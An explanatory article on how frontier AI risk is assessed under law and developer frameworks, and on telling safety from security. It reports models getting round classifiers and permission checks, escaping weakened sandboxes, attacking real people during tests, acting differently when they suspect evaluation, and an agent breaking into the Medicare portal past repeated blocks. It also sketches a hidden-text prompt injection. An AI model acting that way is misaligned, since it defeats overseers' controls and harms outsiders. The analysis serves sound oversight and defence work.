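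The statute is narrower in another way, because a model that evades control poses a catastrophic risk in law only if a single incident could foreseeably pass the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The rules on reporting incidents cover some cases below that threshold. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists loss of control that causes death or bodily injury among the reportable incidents, and one injured person is enough. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. This rule does not apply if the deception happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out, because developers would otherwise have to report their own successful tests.

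Loss of control and misuse can depend on the same ability. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit serious software flaws. Most commentators treated this as a misuse problem. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) urged policymakers to consider loss of control instead. A model that can break into a company's computers for a criminal may also be able to escape the environment its developer confines it to, and vetting customers does little to prevent that.

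### Testing a model, step by step

The statutes require a framework but leave most of its contents to the developer. In published frameworks, developers name the catastrophic outcomes, set thresholds, evaluate the model, apply safeguards and judge the remaining risk, in roughly that order.

Anthropic's August 2026 assessment names three dangers, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. The list is not exhaustive. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Both lists include research ability because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could bring about every other danger sooner, before anyone has prepared for it.

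Developers then set thresholds for the capabilities that would make the danger serious. Anthropic describes its weapons thresholds in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and its research measure in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Danger | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | CB-1: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make one | "High": the model gives such a person meaningful help to create a known threat |
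| New kinds of weapon | CB-2: the model could do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits such weapons | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human intervention |
| Automated AI research | A sustained doubling of the pace of development that is due to AI | "High": the model is worth a mid-career engineer to every researcher. "Critical": a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
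| Misalignment | A rating in words, such as "low" | No threshold. OpenAI lists related abilities, such as undermining safeguards, for further research |

The weapons thresholds are similar, but the research thresholds differ considerably. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal pace of research, while OpenAI's upper threshold is about five times the normal pace. Two companies with identical models could therefore publish different answers to the same question, each correct under its own framework.

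The next step is to test what the model can do. Testers remove the safeguards that would normally make it refuse, because a refusal would look like inability. For some of these tests, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model. In others, experts work on a hard problem with the model, and graders judge the result.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes figures from an exercise of this kind for Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission has so far scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided that the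 model had not reached CB-2.

Testers study a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, because a model might be able to sabotage a project and never try, or might try often and fail. To study tendencies, they put the model in situations where it could misbehave and watch what it does when nobody has asked for harm. Developers can also monitor how their own staff use the model. In less than 0.01% of Mythos 5.1's monitored work, Anthropic found it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting subordinate agents with the checks turned off. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal of its own.

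The safeguards depend on which danger the tests reveal. A developer can limit misuse by blocking certain requests or restricting who gets access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes two products that are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Blocking users is less helpful against misalignment, so developers rely more on monitors, restricted environments and human review of the model's changes to code.

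The last step is to judge whether the risk is low enough. The hospital had a limit of one serious harm in ten years, but frontier AI safety has no agreed unit for such a limit, and the developer usually makes the decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to two of the company's thresholds, for automated research and for new weapons. Both changes may be justified, since a threshold written two years earlier can turn out to measure the wrong thing. But findings of "below the threshold" in two successive reports are comparable only if the threshold stayed the same.

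Outside review helps, though its value depends on the reviewers' access. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the misalignment part of that report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

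### What "low" means for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. Anthropic's recent system cards call this the risk of "catastrophic harm from misalignment", so the rating covers the model doing something disastrous that nobody asked for. It does not cover helping someone make a weapon, which Anthropic judges against CB-1 and CB-2, or how often the model gets a dose wrong.

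Until August 2026 Anthropic had rated this risk "very low". It raised the estimate to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic says it did so because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations left it more uncertain.

The August report supports the rating with a chain of claims that works much like a safety case. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and it considers it very unlikely that the models have severe, undetected misalignment across all situations. If the models misbehave anyway, Anthropic thinks monitors and other barriers are "likely" to prevent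 a catastrophe when the misalignment is known or occasional, and "somewhat likely" to do so when it is hidden and pervasive.

Anthropic also considers its customers' use of the models less likely to cause a catastrophe than use inside the company. That makes sense, because a model that helps write the company's code and train its successors has opportunities to cause serious harm that a hospital's dosing assistant lacks. But it means that a "low risk" rating on a system card is mainly an assessment of use inside Anthropic, even when the reader is a hospital.

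Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, and gave its models tasks inside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier model. The fall from 39% is large enough to suggest a real change in behaviour, but the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to show that Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5.

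The 3.1% figure cannot go into the hospital's formula, although a hospital would find an error rate of about one in 32 alarming. The designers built the scenarios to give the model an opportunity, so they occur far more often in the test than in ordinary work. Reading a file outside a sandbox is also far from a catastrophe, though the test measures a tendency that could contribute to one. To get from 3.1% to "low", Anthropic relies mostly on the rest of its argument.

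Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment, but complains that the ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes", because Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel whether the new model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz wants to know what score would have triggered CB-2, and disputes the decision on automated research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, while the company's threshold is a sustained factor of 2. The estimate is too uncertain and too close to that threshold to show on its own whether Anthropic has reached it.

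### Why a model that suspects a test weakens the evidence

All of these tests assume that a model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. In early December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, published results that make this assumption harder to rely on. In 96% of runs in its pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

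A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure whether models acted on it by examining their internal activity during its automated behavioural audit. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test appeared to influence something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

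A short calculation shows why that matters. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which suspicion affects how the model behaves, $t$ its rate of misconduct in those runs, and $r$ its rate in the others. If the others resemble real use, the test measures

$$m = a \times t + (1 - a) \times r$$

In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever suspicion affects it, so $t$ is zero and the real rate could be as high as $m/(1-a)$. With a measured rate of 3.1%, the real rate could be up to 5.4% if suspicion affected 43% of runs, and up to 77.5% if it affected 96%. The first limit is close to the measured rate, but the second is so high that the test would be almost no guide to real use. The percentages come from different tests, so neither result is an estimate for Mythos 5.2. But they show that a low score loses most of its value when suspicion affects nearly every run, unless testers can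 also show that the model behaves the same way without suspicion.

Bad behaviour in a test is still evidence of how a model may behave outside it. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore advises evaluators not to dismiss misconduct on the grounds that the model believed nothing was real, since it may hold the same belief when it is wrong.

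Specialists disagree about how much tests of this kind can show. AISI interviewed 25 experts from developers, governments, charities and universities for an earlier report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* They were split over whether results from "honeypots", controlled scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, mean much. AISI's overall view was that current methods largely work for today's systems but depend on features that may not last, such as models' limited ability to game evaluations. Mythos 5.2's results are an example of this limit weakening.

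### The hospital under the legal test

At its original rate, the hospital's assistant caused an expected 1.2 serious harms a year. If 100 hospitals used it the same way, the expected total would be 120, more than twice the number of people in California's definition. This still would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law, because each wrong dose is a separate incident that injures one patient, and the definition does not cover the combined harm from separate incidents over a year.

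A single cause could bring the harms closer together. Suppose the supplier sent a faulty update to all 100 hospitals and dangerous errors became ten times as common. The hospitals could then expect about 100 serious harms a month instead of 10, and would pass 50 in a little over two weeks. Even if the update counted as one incident, the risk would fall outside the definition, because a wrong dose is not help with a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control. A dosing error that killed a thousand patients in one night would fall outside it for the same reason. The list of conduct therefore excludes more than the floor of 50 does, which people who remember only the number are likely to miss.

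The assistant is still unsafe. It exceeds each hospital's limit twelvefold, and a health regulator would have good reason to stop it. But the supplier could still truthfully say that the assistant poses no catastrophic risk under California law.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a record of correct doses as evidence of frontier safety. Imagine that the assistant worked for ten years in all 100 hospitals without one wrong dose. The record would be excellent evidence that it gets doses right, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant would help someone build a weapon, because no nurse ever asked it to. Fable and Mythos might give a nurse the same dose every time, even though they respond very differently to a question about a pathogen.

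### Estimating a catastrophe that has never happened

Engineers who work with pumps or aircraft have reason to distrust these ratings, because their own risk estimates come largely from counting failures, such as how often a part breaks or a pilot misreads a dial. The pharmacist could count 50 dangerous errors a month, but nobody can count pandemics that an AI model helped to start. Someone might guess that such a pandemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 100,000 people, which works out to 10 expected deaths a year. Someone else might guess 1 in 100 and get 1,000 expected deaths. The wrong doses in 100 hospitals look like the bigger problem under the first guess but not under the second. Observation would take too long to settle this, because showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

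Nuclear engineers have faced a version of this problem. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, although no American commercial reactor had yet had such an accident. The study combined the known failure rates of parts such as valves and pumps with estimates of human error. Four years later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. The accident made people doubt the study's numbers, but the method had correctly drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes. AI developers cannot use this method directly, because a trained model has no parts with known failure rates. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, so a second copy that checks the first may miss the same errors.

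The usual reply is that waiting for failure data is unacceptable when the failure is irreversible. Bostrom argued in a 2002 paper that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error, because there may be nobody left to learn from the error. The reply is convincing for a pandemic or a permanent loss of control, but weaker for some of the harms in the statutes. If a cyberattack destroyed $1 billion of property, people could repair the damage and study what went wrong, as they do after a hurricane.

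At most, the reply justifies acting without good data; it cannot show that any particular estimate is right. A developer could use it to defend almost any precaution, and a critic could use it to reject almost any model. Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence. A developer can count sandbox escapes, attacks on strangers during tests and attempts to avoid monitoring, as the pharmacist counts errors that slip past the checks. Anthropic made this kind of adjustment when it changed its rating from "very low" to "low". But neither rating has a number attached, so it is hard to say how many more such incidents would prove "low" wrong.

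## How to decide whether a risk is a safety or a security matter

If a model broke out of a test environment, a company's IT staff would call it a security breach, while frontier developers usually treat it as a safety problem. The choice of word affects who investigates, which tests they run and what they accept as proof of a fix. Security here means protection against deliberate attack or unauthorised access, although some documents use the word for national security.

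People separate safety from security by asking whether anyone meant harm, whether the system caused the harm or suffered it, or whether someone breached a protected property such as confidentiality. These tests usually give the same answer for ordinary accidents and hacking, but often give different answers for misuse and for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking their own actions.

### Intent

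Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as staying resilient against intentional attacks. Their example is a message from Alice to Bob. Alice can attach a checksum, a number computed from the text, and Bob can recompute it to see whether noise on the line has changed the message. A checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key they share.

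A checksum would reveal that a faulty cable had garbled a prescription, but not that somebody had rewritten it, because that person could also recompute the checksum. Unlike noise, an attacker adapts to a defence, so intent is a good guide to which defence will work.

But intent is often hard to establish. If a tenfold overdose appears in a patient's record, the pharmacist may not know for weeks whether a tired doctor or an intruder typed it, and has to protect the patient either way. Some people also attack a system without any serious aim. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe casual users who feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and give the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of what can result.

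### Direction of harm

Engineers who work on railways and power stations often decide by the direction of the harm instead. In *Security Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. "Environment" means everything outside the system, including patients and nurses.

This test doesn't require anyone to guess at motives, but it does require people to agree on where the system ends. A corrupted patient record is an outside threat if the system is the dosing assistant, but an internal fault if the system is the whole hospital. Two departments that draw the boundary in different places can therefore reach different answers about the same event.

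### The property under protection

Security specialists often start from three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information, integrity means that nobody has altered it without authority, and availability means that a system works when people need it. For the dosing assistant, confidentiality might apply to patients' records, integrity to the table of approved doses, and availability to the assistant's ability to answer at three in the morning.

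Specialists can test these properties before anyone gets hurt. Qi and colleagues use this point in a dispute about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They argue that the developer needs to protect the guardrail itself, so breaking it is a security failure even if the resulting instructions are useless. They were replying to critics who had argued that bomb-making instructions from jailbroken models were too naive to be dangerous. They also expected the potential harm to grow as models improved. Their argument is stronger now that anyone who broke Claude Fable's guardrails could get much of what Mythos customers must apply for.

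Accidents can damage these properties too. A power cut makes the assistant unavailable without any attacker, so a loss of availability doesn't by itself show that a risk is a security matter. It helps to ask whether someone or something got past a control without permission.

*Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of safety engineering, describes both safety and security as protecting an asset from an undesired event that an agent causes. Security might mean protecting information from unauthorised access by an attacker. Safety means protecting a person, an animal or the environment from injury caused by the system itself. People who identify the asset, event and agent have to say what they are worried about before they argue over what to call it.

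### Two tests at once: the SEMA framework

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, aimed to expose hidden differences between definitions of safety and security. SEMA stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental, so the framework combines direction with intent. They applied it to definitions from the power grid, nuclear power generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between the sectors.

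Applied to the hospital, the two distinctions give four kinds of event:

| | Accidental | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| **The system harms its surroundings** | The assistant misreads a weight and proposes an overdose | Someone uses the assistant to work out a lethal dose for a victim |
| **The surroundings harm the system** | A burst pipe floods the server room | A criminal locks the hospital's files and demands a ransom |

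Few people would dispute that the misread weight is a safety matter and the ransom a security matter. The other two events are harder to label because the two tests give opposite answers. If we sort by intent, the poisoner is a security problem and the burst pipe a safety problem. Sorting by direction reverses the labels, making the poisoner a safety problem, because the harm falls on someone outside the system, and the pipe a security problem. Many arguments about terminology are about these two kinds of case.

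When classifying misuse, Lin and colleagues look first at intent, so they treat deliberately exploiting a model to cause harm as a security matter. Qi and colleagues instead start with the direction of harm and treat intent as a difference in historical emphasis between the two fields. They think attackers are becoming an important part of safety work too, especially for existential risk.

The intent-based definition is hard to apply when an attack injures someone. Lin and colleagues call the hijacking of a self-driving car a security breach and the resulting crash a safety failure. But their definition limits safety to unintended harm, and the hijacker meant the car to crash, so the harm isn't a safety matter unless "unintended" means unintended by the developer. Qi and colleagues' approach fits this case more easily because it treats the cause as a security failure and the harm to people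 outside as a safety matter. Their approach is better for making sure somebody takes responsibility for the injury, while Lin and colleagues' is better for choosing a defence.

Other researchers disagree about whether AI safety or AI security is the broader field. Qi and colleagues cite work that treats many security problems as part of AI safety, and a definition from the security community that treats AI safety as part of AI security.

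### Where official documents put misuse

The NIST framework deals with attackers mainly under section 3.3, "Secure and Resilient", rather than section 3.2, "Safe". NIST lists common security concerns such as adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), data poisoning (tampering with training data) and model theft. It also says resilience covers "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data". A supplier could therefore follow section 3.2 carefully without considering malicious users.

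In November 2026, NIST released a draft report on adversarial machine learning, which it describes as focused on attacks on agentic systems and how to mitigate them (NIST, 2026). The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its glossary covers security-related terms. Comments close on 18 December 2026, so the terms could still change.

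Frontier documents often put misuse under safety. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, counts preventing the use of AI for "nefarious purposes" as part of safety. The report uses "security" only for resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code. Under that division, a terrorist asking a model for help is a safety problem, and a spy stealing the model is a security problem. The NIST framework puts both under "Secure and Resilient".

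### Three cases from the hospital and beyond

Suppose the dosing assistant uses a patient's outdated weight and proposes too much of a drug. This is a safety matter by all three tests, because nobody intended harm, the harm goes from the system to the patient, and nobody bypassed a control.

Now suppose a referral letter in the patient's record contains an instruction to ignore kidney function, written in white text on a white background. The nurse can't see it, but the model reads it. Because language models take in data and instructions as one stream of text, the assistant may treat the line as a command and propose an overdose. Specialists call this prompt injection. It is a security matter because somebody deliberately planted the instruction and damaged the integrity of the assistant's work, and it is also a safety matter because it endangers a patient.

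The hospital's earlier risk estimate would not cover this attack. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to cause a failure every time, even if it happens by accident only once in a million times. At 120,000 queries a year, the hospital would expect such an accident about once every eight years, but an attacker who knew the trigger could put it in every letter.

The pump limit may not help either. Netkachova and Bloomfield warn that attacks can undermine the independence of safety barriers. If the pump sets its limit from the same record, an attacker might use the hidden text to mislead the assistant and a false weight to give the pump the wrong limit.

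A similar failure could happen with no attacker. A doctor might paste a template into a patient record that includes the words "always use the standard adult dose", and the assistant might follow that instruction. If we classify by intent, this is a safety matter and the white text is a security matter, but both need the same repair. The hospital has to stop the assistant from following instructions in patient records. Ladkin (2015), in *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a mailing-list post about the functional safety standard, argues more generally that a system's properties determine the consequences in the same way whether the cause is accidental or deliberate.

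A request for weapon instructions is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues would call it a security matter because the person intends harm. The direction test makes it a safety matter because the model would be helping to harm people outside the system. The result of the property test depends on how the person gets the instructions. If the model answers without being tricked, nobody has broken into anything, and the fault lies in what the developer let the model do. If the person uses a jailbreak, the guardrail has lost its integrity. It is therefore most useful to treat the possible weapon as a safety matter, and any bypassing of a protection to get the instructions as a security matter too.

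### The Medicare portal: an intrusion without a known attacker

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a government website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which Services Australia runs.

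There it found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) cites the Australian government as saying that the agent accessed public and non-public files. According to the AI Incident Database, it also reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or that it had kept any access.

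Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone intended harm. OpenAI had set a research task, and its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says its models accessed government websites in ways "they were not authorised to". If the intent test requires a person who meant harm, the breach was an accident and so only a safety matter. That is a strange result for Services Australia, which had an intruder on its server and a vulnerability that any criminal could have used.

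Basing the test on the agent's own intent raises two problems. The agent kept going after several refusals, and in an everyday sense it got round them on purpose, but trying to get data is different from trying to do harm. People also disagree about whether software has intentions at all, and Services Australia should not have to settle that question before deciding whether its server has a security problem. Lin and colleagues' examples of adversaries (hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders) are all people or groups of people. An agent that searches for a way past a barrier can do what a hacker does without matching any of these examples.

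The other tests work better here. The direction test depends on whose system is being considered. The incident is a safety matter for OpenAI because its agent harmed its surroundings, and a security matter for Services Australia because the agent attacked its system from outside. Under the property test, the agent breached confidentiality when it read non-public files and integrity when it wrote a file of its own. Both count as breaches whether or not the agent had a motive.

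| Case | Intent | Direction of harm | Protected property | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose from an old weight | Safety | Safety | No unauthorised breach | Safety |
| Overdose from hidden instructions | Security | Both | Integrity | Both |
| Request for weapon instructions | Security | Safety | None, unless the person defeats a guardrail | Safety, or both if there is a jailbreak |
| Medicare portal | Safety, if only a human motive counts | Both, depending on whose system | Confidentiality and integrity | Both |

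The safety side of the Medicare case falls mostly under frontier AI safety. According to OpenAI, the breach endangered no patient, so a trustworthy AI list would give it little weight as a risk to life or health. It matters more as evidence of what an agent might do when a barrier blocks its assigned task. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs, so nobody appears to have stopped it at the time.

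OpenAI used the language of both safety and security. It filed its apology under "Safety" on its website but called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". It also wrote of the need to respond to AI cyber behaviour "whether malicious or unintentional", which comes close to abandoning the intent test.

OpenAI's first message to Services Australia, on 10 September, was about a "security vulnerability" and went to a public tip-off inbox, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. Information Age reports that nine days passed before the prime minister's office, the country's cyber security officials and its AI Safety Institute learned of the breach. The "security vulnerability" label may have made an unprecedented event look like a routine bug report. But the email also described what the model had done, and OpenAI had already taken about four weeks to send it, so the label explains only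 part of the delay. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), OpenAI conceded in October that it had botched its handling of the incident.

The case is both a safety and a security matter because each organisation has something different to fix. Repairing Services Australia's server would not stop OpenAI's agent from trying another one, and restraining the agent would leave the server open to human hackers.

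### Languages with one word for both

Many languages use one everyday word for both safety and security. Spiekermann lists German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. Qi and colleagues add Chinese *anquan* and Russian *bezopasnost*. *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010) explains that writers in French sometimes qualify *sécurité* with *innocuité* (harmlessness) to mean safety, or with *confidentialité* to mean security, although security covers more than confidentiality.

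A translator into English has to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, and the choice can add a distinction that the original doesn't make. A Chinese policy on AI *anquan* may cover accidents, hackers and leaked data, but if the English version is headed "AI safety", a reader may wrongly conclude that it leaves out security. Translating into Chinese can remove a distinction. The NIST list has separate headings for "safe" and "secure and resilient", and a literal Chinese version could easily use *anquan* in both.

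Some translations reverse the usual English meanings of "safety" and "security". In the English version of a French technical article, Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* defines "safety" as protection against terrorism and other malicious acts, except in the phrase "nuclear safety". Someone who skipped the glossary would misunderstand the article.

Zhao (2026), a researcher at Wuhan University, thinks the problem also affects engineering. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao imagines a review of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every identified hazard. An attacker could undermine that claim by installing a false software update that changes how the car perceives obstacles. If the review form has only a single box for *anquan* problems, reviewers may check the list of hazards and never ask how the car verifies updates. Zhao proposes *anbao*, a word already used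 for guarding people and buildings, as the Chinese term for security. Critics say the word doesn't sound like computing, but Zhao replies that "firewall" was once a term in architecture. Official titles of laws and standards would stay the same.

The proposal is sensible, but Zhao supports it with argument and examples and does not measure its effect on reviews. Zhao also accepts that Chinese researchers already know the difference between the two ideas. English speakers have two words and still use them inconsistently, so a second word would help only if people agreed on what it covered.

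The ambiguity has mattered in diplomacy. Qi and colleagues describe how the United States found it easier to share nuclear safety technology with other countries than security technology, because security details could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Negotiators therefore had to specify which one they meant, particularly in translation. An international agreement on "AI safety" could cause similar confusion if one side expects it to include defences against attack and the other doesn't. The most reliable way to classify a translated policy is by the threats it names rather than by its heading. Attackers, passwords and leaks point to security, while faults, injuries and foreseeable errors point to safety.

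### Separate disciplines or joint analysis

The case for keeping the disciplines apart rests mainly on evidence. Safety engineers can often estimate risk from how frequently things go wrong. Security specialists have to assume that an attacker will look for the worst input available. Qi and colleagues describe the difference as one between minimising average loss and minimising the greatest loss an adversary can cause. Let $\theta$ stand for the design of the system, $x$ for an input and $L$ for the resulting harm. With ordinary inputs drawn from a distribution $D$, safety work tries to achieve

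$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)]$$

If $A$ is the set of inputs an attacker could supply, security work tries to achieve

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x \in A} \; L(\theta, x)$$

A filter that stops 99.9% of harmful answers does very well by the first measure. But an attacker who makes 1,000 different attempts, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The filter is still worth having because it prevents a lot of accidental harm. Qi and colleagues complain that people sometimes dismiss such safeguards altogether once someone finds a jailbreak.

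The skills differ too. Safety engineers trace how faults lead to accidents, while security specialists model attackers and try to break in. When one field dominates, the other can be neglected. Qi and colleagues found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 model, and none of the five concerned AI security. Word counts are crude evidence, since a paper can discuss attacks under another name. Medical devices are a better example. US manufacturers already had to follow a risk management process for safety, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Legislation followed in 2022.

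A slogan for joint analysis, "if it's not secure, it's not safe", comes from the title of a 2013 paper by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud. In their later article, Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that a safety case is incomplete and unconvincing if it ignores security. When they examined how security affects safety cases, they found that a significant portion of the argument had to change. For example, an engineer who assumes that two barriers fail independently has to consider an attacker who disables both. Attackers also become more capable over time, which may shorten how long installed equipment remains acceptable.

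They also describe a conflict that separate safety and security teams could miss. Many trains and power plants stop when they detect a fault. This is usually safe, but it also makes it easy for an attacker to shut down a service by causing a fault. A dosing assistant that switches itself off whenever a record looks suspicious would have the same weakness on a busy ward.

A security flaw undermines a safety claim when an attacker could use it to cause a hazard, so the slogan is too strong if taken literally. An intruder who can change only the colour of the assistant's logo, for example, has found a security flaw that endangers nobody. A system can also be secure and still unsafe. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that resists data breaches but has harmful biases.

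An organization can analyze safety and security together without merging the teams or the two terms. Zhao cites a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which the two groups work fairly independently but exchange information at set points. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security and AI safety separately but puts both into a single taxonomy, with 19 attacker objectives on the technical side and 25 categories of harmful content and safety. This suits attacks that combine the two, such as one that gets past a content filter while stealing training data. A hazard that involves no attacker, such as an outdated patient weight in a record, fits less naturally into a structure built around attackers' objectives.

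It is better for safety and security teams to share their analysis of consequences but run separate tests. For example, a hospital's pharmacist and its security team need a single list of the ways a patient could receive a wrong dose. The pharmacist can then count the errors that happen by accident, while the security team tries to cause them deliberately.

### A short decision procedure

1. **Name the system and its owner.** In the Medicare case, the agent belonged to OpenAI and the server to Services Australia. Each owner needs a separate answer.
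2. **Look for harm outside the system.** If the system could injure people or damage property or the environment, or help someone else do so, treat the risk as a safety matter. Include near misses.
3. **Look for a breached control.** If anyone or anything could read, change, disable or use something without permission, treat the risk as a security matter. This doesn't depend on a motive, and the intruder may be software.
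4. **Accept "both" when both apply.** Give each part an owner and a fix, then check whether the breach could cause the harm or disable a protection against it.
5. **Use intent to choose the tests.** For accidents, measure how often they happen. For a person or agent that may search for a way round a barrier, look for the worst result it could achieve.

If a nurse borrows a colleague's password to save time and then opens the wrong patient's record, the hospital has a security matter, because the nurse has bypassed a control, even without meaning any harm. If an AI assistant then proposes a dose for the wrong patient, the hospital has a safety matter as well. A faster login might solve both by removing the nurse's reason to borrow the password.

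## What the names of safety and security institutes say about their work

The UK institute that tested Claude Mythos 5.2 was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. The usual tests associate safety with accidents and security with attackers, but much of the institute's recent work is about models that misbehave when nobody has attacked them. A public body's name often reflects what its government wants to emphasise at the time, so it is a poor guide to what the body does.

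Comparing an institute's stated mission, excluded subjects and published work before and after a renaming is more reliable than relying on its name. Missions are easy to find but tend to be broad. Exclusions are more informative, but governments rarely write them down. Published work is the best evidence, but it appears late, so a report released a month after a renaming was probably under way before it. Some tests of unreleased models never become public.

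| Earlier name | Later name | Date | Main effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | February 2025 | Similar tests, with bias left out and more attention to crime |
| AI Safety Institute (US) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 | Weapons and hacking tests continued, and competition with foreign AI became part of the job |
| AI Safety Institute Consortium (US) | NIST AI Consortium | May 2026 | New goals, but too little public work to compare |
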